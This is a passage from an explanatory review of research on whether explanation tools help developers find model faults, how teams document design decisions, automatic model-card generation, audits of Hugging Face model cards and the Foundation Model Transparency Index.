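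For the unfamiliar images, the pixels' numerical rankings often changed completely even when the heat maps looked alike. A developer could therefore have caught changes by comparing the rankings that they would miss by comparing the heat maps.

### A misleading cue that nobody suspects

The background fault matters most in practice because a model that relies on a misleading cue can score well on ordinary accuracy tests. Explanation tools have looked good at finding such cues in demonstrations, but the researchers usually know what to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, used LIME to show that a model recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

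To find out what happens when they don't, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on hand and knee X-rays and on photographs of dogs. In one version, they put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. In others, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed that a model relied on a cue by adding the cue to new images and counting how many predictions switched to the matching class:

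$$\text{score} = P\bigl(\text{model predicts class } j \text{ with the cue added} \mid \text{it did not predict } j \text{ before}\bigr)$$

A model that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty, and one that scored below 0.1 for every cue counted as sound.

When the researchers chose images that contained the tag, the heat maps from a faulty model highlighted it. The heat maps worked much less well for the blur, which has no distinct shape. They also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag even for models that didn't rely on it. When the researchers used only images without the cue, as a developer who didn't know about it might, the methods gave no reliable sign of a problem.

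The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for release. They warned some of them about possible misleading cues. These are the median ratings out of 5:

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
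| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that no unwarned group clearly rejected the faulty model. Only people who had a warning and also saw scores for named concepts did so. (With this method, the developer names a concept, such as "hospital tag", and measures how much the model's predictions depend on it.)

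The table shows slightly more benefit from explanations than that summary suggests. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4 ("probably"), while those who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the faulty one a 3 ("unsure"). That difference won't stop a release, but it might lead a careful developer to run another test. People who saw influential training images gave every model a 3, so their ratings didn't distinguish the faulty one.

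A reply from the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some of them may be able to detect unsuspected cues. It could be right that the explanations contain this information, but the study with 200 people is more relevant to whether a developer would notice it.

### Testing a suspicion is easier than forming one

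A warning may make so much difference because developers can easily miss a rare fault if they don't know to look for it. Suppose a code from the collections department appears in 2% of a bank's loan files and adds 30 percentage points to the predicted risk wherever it appears. A developer who reads the explanations of 20 random applications has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no file with the code, and would have to read 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

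Ranking the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values over the whole dataset may not help either. If the effects simply add up, the code's SHAP value is 29.4 points in files that have it and −0.6 in all the others. The average size is only about 1.2 points, so ordinary inputs such as debt and income could easily rank above the code. A chart with a dot for every applicant would show a few dots far from the rest, but the census charts also showed a visible anomaly, a spike at 38, and most people explained it away.

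A developer who already suspects the code can check it with a single file that contains it, knowing in advance which result would point to a fault. An explanation that gives the code 29 points confirms the suspicion, and one that gives it none counts against it. Without a suspicion, the developer has to decide which of perhaps thousands of numbers is strange, and can easily think of a reason why almost any of them makes sense. As one data scientist in the census exercise said, "without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me."

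This probably explains why some experienced developers like these tools. In Weber's separate survey of 17 people, half of the experienced participants saw at least some benefit for finding faults and the other half were neutral, while the less experienced ranged from uncertain to sceptical. Weber suggests that experienced users may already know what they are looking for and use the tools to confirm it. This is a real use, but it risks people looking only for what they already believe. The survey measured opinions, and nobody checked whether the users' suspicions were right.

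A developer who already suspects a fault can often test for it without an explanation tool, by deleting the code from some files and running the model again. Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of check to establish which of their models were faulty, and it avoids the false alarms. Explanations are probably more useful when the suspected cue is hard to remove, like the background of a photograph, or when there are too many possible cues to test one by one.

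### Searching with more support

If the difficulty is knowing what to look for, tools that give developers more to compare might do better than a single chart. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) tried this in the most encouraging experiment with practitioners, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a faulty model that recognised ten species of birds. It had learned, for example, to recognise gila woodpeckers by the cactus they sat on. The practitioners could see heat maps, lists of features the model relied on, such as "cactus" or "green body", and right and wrong predictions side by side. They could also read a page on how a bird expert tells the species apart.

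Two thirds of the participants found faults. On average, participants identified 3.5 faults along with suitable corrections, and the best found seven. They often formed an idea from one kind of explanation and checked it with another. In earlier interviews, practitioners described how they would handle a similar task with fewer explanations, and most left out this check.

Three limitations weaken this result somewhat. After letting participants explore, the researchers discussed four specific failures with them, so participants had help with some of the faults they found. The charts of the results leave out three very experienced people who found fewer than two faults because they didn't want to debug by looking at what the model relied on. The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many faults participants would have found with the photographs and error rates alone.

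Participants were worst at spotting when the model was right for a bad reason, a fault that accuracy figures also don't reveal. They concentrated on birds the model got wrong, and generally didn't consider this other kind of fault until the researchers prompted them. A few found such cases by accident while investigating something else. Some also assumed that whatever the heat map highlighted in a correct prediction must be a good reason, and so drew wrong conclusions about the errors. One decided after a few images that the model relied too much on colour, found more images that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking.

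Balayn and colleagues credit much of the success to the interactive design. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested interactive elements in an experiment and found that these elements didn't help practitioners. The two results may be compatible, because the bird tool also supplied comparisons and expert knowledge, which could explain most of the success.

Some separate evidence supports the use of comparisons. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested 46 people with technical backgrounds on a model of Boston house prices. Participants predicted the model's behaviour better when they also saw explanations of wrong predictions and of counterfactual cases. However, SHAP explanations were significantly harder to understand for cases close to the model's dividing line, which for a loan model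 would include every applicant it only just refused. The researchers also had to hide the input names, because people in a trial run had interpreted the explanations using their existing beliefs about things like crime rates.

### Measuring repairs

In studies from 2026, researchers are beginning to test whether tools help people or AI systems fix problems. In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), 21 participants chose repairs for real faults in transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Each participant had an automatic diagnosis in some cases and only ordinary material such as logs in others, a comparison missing from the earlier studies. The researchers deliberately included cases where the diagnosis got the cause wrong, because those are the cases where over-trusting a tool is most risky for a developer.

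*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) uses a code-writing language model in place of a human developer. It gives the model explanations of a faulty agent (a program that has learned to act by trial and error) and scores each explanation method by whether the model's repair works. This allows far more trials than a study with people could, but an explanation that helps a language model might be useless to a person, or vice versa.

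Other recent evidence relies on participants' opinions. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), 18 of 20 participants said that diagrams of what an AI coding agent had done were very helpful or essential for understanding complex failures. They may well be right, since a diagram of recorded steps is easier to check than an estimate of what each input contributed. But participants in Weber's test also had a good impression of LIME and SHAP, and almost none of them found the faults.

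### Faults found in interpretable models

Some of the clearest examples of people finding faults by reading an explanation come from interpretable models. In the best-known example, a model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers suspect asthma patients in the training data did better because they had received care sooner. The pattern was probably real, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent home people who needed treatment.

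Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool for correcting such faults directly in a generalized additive model. Because the model adds up separate curves, a user can redraw one curve without changing the others. The tool shows how each edit affects accuracy, including for particular groups of patients, and records the edits so that users can undo them.

A physician on the team used the tool on a model trained on 26,564 child patients to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The curve for body temperature peaked at about 96°F, although there is no medical reason why a child at 96°F should be at higher risk than one at 95°F. It also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician removed the peak and also flattened the dip, out of worry that the dip would make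 very sick children look safer than they were. The team planned to adapt the edited model for use in a large hospital.

An interpretable model doesn't make faults obvious to everyone. Six of the eleven people in the census exercise saw the same kind of curve, including the one who decided that the spike at 38 made sense. The physician already knew what a temperature curve should look like, so any departure from it looked suspicious. The model provided a complete and faithful set of curves to check, which SHAP can't guarantee for a black box.

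*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) applies a similar idea to images. A concept bottleneck model bases its prediction on a limited set of concepts that people can inspect. In six debugging sessions, computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered misleading so that the researchers could remove them and retrain the model. The developer only has to judge each concept on a list, which is easier than searching for an unknown fault.

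These cases show that people can find and correct serious faults this way, but not how often they do. Nobody planted faults in the sepsis model, so we don't know how many the physician missed. Nor is there an independent check that every edit was an improvement. An expert who smooths away a strange dip might be removing an error or a real effect that medicine hasn't explained yet.

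## How do teams document the decisions behind an algorithm?

The physician who edited the sepsis model's temperature curve had medical reasons, but a developer who takes over the model can't tell what they were from the curve. The reasons for many other choices behind an algorithm are also lost unless someone writes them down.

Teams do write a lot down, in several places. For the bank's loan model, the records might look like this:

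| Record | Who makes it, and when | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment log | Software, at every training run | Settings, data version, test scores |
| Code comments | The developer, while coding | What a line does, sometimes why |
| Notebook | A data scientist, while exploring | Code, charts and notes in one file |
| Ticket | Whoever requests or does a task | "Remove postcode from inputs", plus any discussion |
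| Review form | The developer, before release | Answers to the risk department's questions |
| Datasheet | Whoever assembled the data, ideally from the start | Origin, period and gaps of the loan files |
| Model card | The developer, often near release | Intended use, test results, limits |

Experiment logs tend to be the most complete records because software such as MLflow takes the figures straight from the code. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey et al., 2022) describes notebooks as good scratch pads with poor version control. Developers can also run a notebook's pieces of code in any order, so a note may describe a chart that the code no longer produces. *Symphony* (2022) points out that datasheets and similar documents are static and separate from the data and the model, and that someone has to update them by hand. If a bank retrains its model every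 month, a model card written in January will soon be out of date.

### Results and reasons

An experiment log shows what the team built and how well it scored, while a record of reasons gives the team's reasons for choosing its target, metric and threshold, and lists the options it rejected.

The earlier toy loan model has four equally common kinds of applicant, whose risks of default are 4%, 8%, 12% and 40%. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%. In this example, a repaid loan earns the bank €1,000 and a default costs it €4,000.

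| Decision | Record of results | Record of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Default means three missed payments in a row within two years | Full repayment is closer to what the bank wants, but most loans in the file are still running |
| Metric | Profit of €450 per application; accuracy 79% | Approving everyone would be 84% accurate but earn only €200 per application |
| Threshold | Refuse above 20% | Above 20%, the bank loses money on the average loan |
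| Inputs | A list without postcode | Postcode improved the test score slightly but could stand in for ethnic origin |

The second row shows how results can mislead when the reasons for a decision aren't recorded. Refusing the riskiest group lowers the model's accuracy because 60% of that group would have repaid. A new developer who finds only the accuracy figures in the log might conclude that the refusal limit is a mistake and remove it.

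Nobody can recover the reason for the limit by studying the model either, since any limit between 12% and 40% would currently produce the same decisions. The reason becomes important when circumstances change. The bank breaks even at a risk of

$$p = \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain} + \text{loss}} = \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 4{,}000} = 20\%$$

If interest rates rise and a repaid loan earns €1,500, the break-even risk becomes about 27%. A developer needs to know where the 20% came from to see that it is out of date and update it.

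### A car-loan model without the hard cases

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes a project in which the reasons mattered as much as the results. Passi worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews and over 400 pages of field notes. One of the company's subsidiaries passed the details of people with poor credit to car lenders and dealers, and wanted to predict which of these people would get a loan.

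The data scientist on the project, whom the study calls Max, had rough credit-score ranges for about 100,000 of a million people. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that lenders usually approved people with scores above 500, so the team stopped predicting approval and began predicting whether a score was above 500. Many people, however, were in the 476 to 525 range, which straddles that cutoff. Max deleted them all from the data after several other ways of handling them made the model less accurate. After that, 76% of the people the model placed above 500 really had scores above 500.

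A team could correctly record the 76% in an experiment log and still mislead a reader who didn't know that people near 500 had been deleted from the data. People near 500 still apply for car loans, and they are the hardest to classify. If they made up a fifth of the people the model placed above 500, and the model was right about only half of them, the figure would fall to about 71%.

The business staff received a slide presentation with the figures and a short note on the technique. They disliked the figures, couldn't tell how the model produced its results, and didn't trust it enough even for a pilot test. Max thought understanding how the model made decisions was "not that important". A fuller explanation might not have saved the project, because the staff also thought the accuracy was too low, but it would have given them something else to discuss.

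A decision to leave data unchanged is sometimes worth recording. Max noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month, suspected an error and wanted to fix it. Two senior colleagues told him to leave the data alone, because people with good salaries can also have debts or a past bankruptcy. Anyone who later works with the file will probably suspect the same error and, without a note of that conversation, may well delete the records of genuine applicants.

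Passi and Jackson found that the company strongly emphasized documenting code but documented less of how data scientists prepared data, selected models and constructed inputs. They tried to change this by starting detailed records of projects and decisions. Deng and colleagues cite the study as evidence that teams didn't document their choice of metrics. Passi and Jackson don't mention metrics in their remarks on documentation, but they do describe a disagreement about one. In a project to predict which customers would cancel a service, the technology chief of another subsidiary wanted to catch as many departing customers as possible, even if that meant false alarms, but the data scientists tuned their models to avoid false alarms. Someone reading the code later could easily assume that the client had asked for this.

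This was one company, and it wasn't research-driven, so its documentation habits may have been worse than average. But Bhat and colleagues cite an interview study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations that also identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting models into use. Teams lost knowledge of key decisions when model documentation was missing.

### From voluntary work to an assigned duty

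Studies from 2018 to 2022 often found no documentation of fairness, transparency and similar concerns, according to the review by Deng and colleagues. Where documentation existed, individuals usually wrote it on their own initiative and got little credit. The review reports that Heger and colleagues (2022) found data documentation to be piecemeal and narrow in scope, with little connection to goals such as fairness. Citing Chang and Custis (2022), it adds that practitioners had few incentives to document their work and that gaps in the records made it harder to pass knowledge between teams. *ABOUT ML* (2019), a survey of documentation proposals, notes that most industry proposals came from large multinational technology companies and that teams with fewer resources may need a different process.

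More recent studies describe documentation as part of the job of designated staff, who record how they evaluated a model's outputs for possible harms and how the system behaves after release. Some teams keep internal databases of failures and user-reported incidents. Five studies in the review report wider use of datasheets, model cards or system cards. In two others, the quality of documentation for continuous model evaluation counted towards some practitioners' performance targets, which gave them a reason to keep up this laborious work.

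Two studies are too few to show that such targets are common, and some of the apparent change could come from interviewing more specialists, as with explanation tools. But dedicated staff and performance targets barely appear in the earlier studies, so some of the change is probably real.

However, the growth seems to be mostly in records of results. The newly assigned duties largely concern evaluations, monitoring and incidents. Deng and colleagues still list calls, including from Heger and colleagues, for teams to document early choices such as how they formulated the problem and selected their data. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found a similar imbalance in public model cards, which emphasise capabilities and reliability and neglect explainability. Performance targets could make this imbalance worse, since a manager can count completed test reports much more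 easily than judge whether a team had a good reason for its target.

Older problems also persist. Teams within one company follow different standards, it is often unclear who owns a document, and models change faster than people can update their documentation.

### Prompts in the developer's notebook

Developers might record more if the software they already use reminded them to. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebook program JupyterLab that shows the sections of a model card in a panel beside the code. Hovering over a section's title brings up a short description of what belongs there. Some sections link to good examples, and DocML warns anyone who exports a card with empty sections. It also links sections to the code they describe, so a reader can jump from the data cleaning section to the relevant lines.

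The researchers tested DocML on 16 people who had each shared at least one model before. They told everyone about model cards, then gave DocML to a random half. Participants first chose between two models and completed the card for their choice, then built a new model and updated the card, with about 20 minutes for each task. The card participants started from didn't match the code in three places, and the researchers didn't tell them this.

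| | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote something about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Mismatches fixed, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

The first row is encouraging but weak evidence that the tool prompts people to write about ethics. If the tool made no difference and three of the 16 participants were going to write about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group. One of the three also got the tool only at the end of the second task because of a technical fault. Two of the three noted that the model used race and ethnicity, and the third wrote about sensitive inputs and the possible effects on two groups of people.

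The second row suggests that links to the code didn't help people correct the card. This is a little surprising, because nearly everyone with DocML used the links, while most people without it struggled to find the relevant code. Perhaps 20 minutes was too short. People without DocML also often corrected the card but not the notebook's own notes, so the two disagreed. DocML mostly prevented this error because it keeps the text of the card inside the notebook, which leaves only one version to correct.

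The researchers acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study reminders, because both groups had just heard about model cards. In everyday work, the panel might have a larger effect because it could be the only reminder a developer gets. But developers might also learn to ignore it.

### Model cards drafted by language models

A language model may be able to write model cards when developers don't. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) presents MCGenie, a tool that gives a language model the files that accompany a published model, such as configuration files and any research paper, along with a template that describes each section of the card. The language model fills in the sections, cites the files it used and writes "Insufficient information" where the files contain too little. The researchers tested MCGenie on 48 popular models from Hugging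 Face, a site for sharing models, all of which already had long cards for comparison.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, assembled a much larger test, with 2,541 reference cards for models and datasets. Language models wrote these reference cards too, in three steps:

1. A retriever cuts the research paper and the online documentation into overlapping pieces. It scores each piece for relevance from 0 to 4 and notes which parts of the card the piece could help fill in.
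2. Three small language models each draft the card from this evidence, with supporting quotations.
3. A larger language model, the editor, checks the drafts against the sources and merges them.

Two human experts rated a sample of 100 cards and preferred the edited versions to an unedited draft. The researchers then asked ten language models to write the cards from the research paper alone.

#### How good are the drafts?

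Toma and colleagues first compared the wording of the generated cards with that of the originals and found an average similarity of 0.9 out of 1, but the highest scores went to sections that were empty or nearly empty in both versions. In a more informative second test, the language models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each section against the files it cited, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards and one to three faulty sections in each of the other 22.

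About 60% of the errors misreported a cited source, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were claims the files didn't support. In the remaining 17%, the jury couldn't confirm the citation. The researchers didn't check by hand whether the alleged errors were real, and in two cases the jury's objection concerned a file it hadn't received. The jury may also have missed errors.

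Developers' own files sometimes contain conflicting information. The generated card for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, lists 80 audio channels, as the paper does, but the configuration file lists 128. A person could easily have made the same mistake. A generator that reported such conflicts instead of choosing one figure would be useful even to a team that prefers to write its own cards.

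Zhang and colleagues also measured how complete the drafts were, as the share of fields filled in on the reference card that were also filled in on the generated card. The best language model scored 79% on model cards and 70% on dataset cards. Averaged over all ten language models, completeness was above 70% for basic facts about a model but below 50% for ethics and maintenance. In one passage they attribute the gaps to sparse sources, and in another to language models' trouble with long documents.

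The winner, a Qwen model, had also served as the retriever for the reference cards, and a larger Qwen model was one of the three judges of quality, so the winner's lead may partly reflect these overlaps. The language models in both studies are also at least a generation old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes and leave less out.

#### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Better language models won't supply reasons that nobody recorded. When Toma and colleagues withheld the research paper, the generated cards changed much more than when they withheld the configuration files. The sections on why the developers had chosen their training and test data were among those that changed most. Much of the reasoning in a generated card therefore comes from explanations that people had already written in the paper.

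The bank's loan model has no research paper. A generator could read the code, logs and tickets and correctly report a refusal limit of 20%. But if nobody had written down what the bank earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default, the generator could only leave the reason for the limit blank or make one up. Invention is a realistic risk. In another experiment, Toma and colleagues told a language model to rearrange existing cards without adding anything, and about 10% of the sections still needed corrections for invented or misread content. These were mostly descriptive sections, such as those on intended users and ethics, where the language model sometimes inferred intentions that the authors hadn't stated.

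An invented reason is worse than a blank because readers will mistake it for the team's own. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check. A language model might be more useful for generating questions about the team's reasons than for writing the reasons itself. For example, it could identify from the log that accuracy fell from 84% to 79% when the team introduced the refusal limit, then prompt the developer to explain why the team kept the limit.

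### Paperwork or reflection?

Practitioners in several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed fear that their responsible-AI work, including documentation, is turning into box-ticking. They mostly blame a lack of time and staff. Deng and colleagues add a legal explanation, based on research into American anti-discrimination law. Because the law was vague, companies set up formal procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence, even where the companies' practices stayed the same. Later researchers found a similar pattern in privacy law.

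The AI Act could have the same effect. Annex IV requires the reasons for the main design choices, but a bank could meet this requirement by having someone write down plausible reasons a week before an inspection. An inspector can check the 20% limit against the code, but would find it much harder to verify that the team considered full repayment as a target and rejected it, unless someone recorded this at the time.

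Supporters of documentation reply that writing it makes developers think. This is why the creators of datasheets wanted people to answer the questions themselves, and it is a strong argument against leaving the whole job to a language model. *ABOUT ML* finds that the proposals it surveys all try to make practitioners reflect on ethical concerns at every stage.

There is less evidence that this works. The three DocML users who wrote about ethics had at least considered an issue nobody in the other group mentioned, but noting that a model uses race is easier than deciding whether it should. Deng and colleagues also list a 2021 study by Boyd. According to its title, datasheets help engineers notice ethical issues in training data. An engineer could get that benefit by reading a datasheet someone else wrote, so this doesn't show whether writing one helps.

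The same form can be paperwork in one team and prompt useful thought in another, probably depending largely on when people fill it in. At the major bank where staff wrote a "model white paper" before building the model, the document was for compliance, but the compliance team also saw it early enough to object to an input. If the loan team explains its choice of inputs before training, a colleague can still point out that postcode might stand in for ethnic origin. If the team writes the same explanation after release, it is mainly justifying what the bank has already done.

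Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators should ask organisations to justify their trade-offs and show how they addressed the risks they identified, instead of imposing rigid templates. A company could apply a similar test to its own forms by counting how many led to a different input, a different threshold or a cancelled release. If 200 forms in a year changed nothing, they are probably a formality, although developers may be fixing problems before filling them in because they expect the questions.

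## What does published documentation contain and leave out?

Outsiders can read the documents that developers publish, but they can't see how many of a bank's internal forms changed a decision. Most large audits of published documents have used Hugging Face, a model-sharing site where every model has a page that can hold a model card.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that only 32,111 (43%) of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. They used a keyword search to identify each card's sections. For example, a mention of CO2 counted as a section on environmental impact.

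| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model, but fewer than one model card in five had a section on limitations or test results. Cards for the most downloaded models were more complete, but the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), reports that only 20% of the top 100 had every section Hugging Face recommends. Sections on limitations became less common between 2020 and 2022.

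Developers put little thought into some sections. Model-building software had apparently written 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Liang and colleagues welcome this because it makes developers more aware of their emissions, but an automatically written section doesn't show that anyone took those emissions into account. Among the top 100 cards, about 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production". Readers can learn from such a warning that they should be careful, but not what goes wrong. Evaluation sections tended to give scores for a whole test set, although the inventors of model cards had wanted separate results for different groups of people.

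### Adding cards to models that lacked them

To test whether model cards affect how much people use a model, a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. The cards took about 40 minutes each to write and averaged nearly 600 words. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

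Downloads of the first 26 models to get cards rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison group. A week later, the team added cards to the other 16 models. Their downloads rose by 29%, though the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 48%. The comparison group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have reduced downloads in the comparison group too. The trial leaves it unclear whether cards increase downloads. Download counts also don't measure whether anyone read the card or used the model more carefully because of it.

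### Explainability and ethics in newer cards

Explainability is one of the topics that model cards cover least. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent. Interpretability appeared in about 20% of the cards, the lowest share of any topic. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety tests and 60% covered bias, though often superficially. The original model card template has no section on explainability, which may partly explain why cards rarely cover it.

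The figures for evaluation reporting, 15% of cards and over 90% three years later, can't be compared directly. Mamirov and colleagues picked a small sample to cover different types and sizes of model, and they rated topics rather than looking for standard sections. Their sample contained 947 different section names, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A keyword search could easily miss some of these, so the 2022 figures may be too low. The 20% for interpretability is also rough, because even if the 100 cards were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 29%.

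Puhlfürß and colleagues compiled 43 requirements from 26 ethics guidelines and other sources, then checked ten model cards against them. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models that were trending in early 2025. All ten cards covered the quality of the data, the training process or the results. Under seventeen of the guidelines, developers should explain how they protect the privacy of people in the data, but none of the ten cards included this explanation. One researcher did most of the coding, and ten cards are too few for precise estimates. However, the sample favoured praised cards and popular models, so ordinary cards probably omit more.

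### What popular models' cards contain

The largest recent study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least popular 80%. It excluded recent uploads, small files and models with fewer than two likes. When models were ranked by downloads, the popular ones had cards with a median of 451 words, against 234 for the unpopular ones. They also had more code examples and more links to papers and software. But the groups overlap a lot, so a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one only about 65% of the time.

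Wu and colleagues point out that their data can't establish causation. Longer cards may attract users, or developers with more staff may produce both better models and longer cards. Their main measurements also don't distinguish a card that discusses a model's weaknesses from one that is long because it contains a lot of code.

Of 18 popular cards reviewed by hand, 12 covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. That is two thirds, but with so few cards the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 84%. The sampled cards were also unusually long, with a median of more than 1,000 words, so typical popular cards may well cover these subjects less often.

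### Developers who build on open models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. If a bank adapted one to summarise applicants' letters, its developers would depend on someone else's documentation to explain the model's behaviour. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that model cards don't serve such developers well.

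They examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026, using keywords to find safety information:

| What the documentation included | Models (of 500) |
|---|---|
| A model card | 498 |
| Safety-related content | 376 |
| A licence | 425 |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 106 |

Nearly all the models had cards, but Chae and colleagues object that the safety sections often give a general warning, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without details of how anyone tested the model or when it failed. Cards also rarely explain how other models influenced the one they describe. Developers often train a model on text or feedback from another model, and the new model can reproduce the earlier one's tendencies. If the bank's summaries left out certain complaints, its developers couldn't tell from the card whether the omission came from an earlier model.

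The data behind these models is also hard to trace. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. The AI Act won't fully solve this, because it mostly exempts models under free and open-source licences from the duty to inform downstream developers.

Among these 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords the documentation contained. This and the finding that popular models have longer cards can both be true, because the 500 were all very popular and much of a card's extra length may be code and links rather than information about risk. Keyword counts are also a crude measure, since they don't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer.

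Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card that describes a model's origins and its observed behaviour under realistic misuse. They deliberately leave out "abstract principles" such as explainability, whereas Puhlfürß and colleagues want model documentation to cover it. The useful part for the bank would be concrete information, such as whether anyone has tested an explanation method on this model and how well it worked.

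Critics of compulsory disclosure say that documents such as privacy notices are expensive to produce and often fail to inform people. Chae and colleagues respond that the readers of model cards have more technical skill than ordinary consumers. That is a fair point about a bank's engineers, but their skill doesn't show that they would choose or adapt a model differently after reading a safety card. The paper does not settle how to measure whether its proposals would reduce misuse.

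### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A card covers one model, but the developer may publish other information in policies, reports and blog posts. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, scores whole companies that build large general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about the company and its flagship model, worth one point each. Of these questions, 34 are about what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are about its distribution and use.

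Two team members scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average was 40.7 out of 100, which the paper's summary gives as 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. Two other companies that sell mainly to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The averages also varied by topic:

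| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and subjects of the training data | 15% |
| How much and for what people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power | 26% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, which would help readers judge whether a model had solved a problem or reproduced a memorized answer. Only four published risk evaluations when they released their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a product, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

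IBM's score shows that a company can answer almost all of these questions. IBM published the cost of one model, about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. But a high score doesn't always mean a company has the information, because the scorers also gave a point if a company said it lacked some information and named who had it. IBM and Writer, for instance, said they lacked key facts about how their customers use their models.

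A different scoring method can produce a very different ranking. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to score public documentation for 50 models, giving 45% of the weight to safety tests and severe risks. xAI was among the leaders, at around 80%. The Index gave xAI no points for its disclosures on risks or on the safeguards built into its model, so the extra weight on safety can't explain the difference. Timing may explain part of it, since the Index scored Grok 3 and Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for the newer Grok 4.1. The language models may also have given credit for vaguer statements than the Index's scorers did.

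### Has transparency really declined?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Much of that fall could come from changes in how the researchers compiled the Index.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The original 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Companies | 14 | 13, including 4 new ones |
| Companies that filed their own report | 14 | 7 |

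The new questions are often harder. In 2024, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for.

The four new companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all scored well below average. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half the fall from 2024. Five of the 2024 developers also dropped out, which makes the two averages even less comparable.

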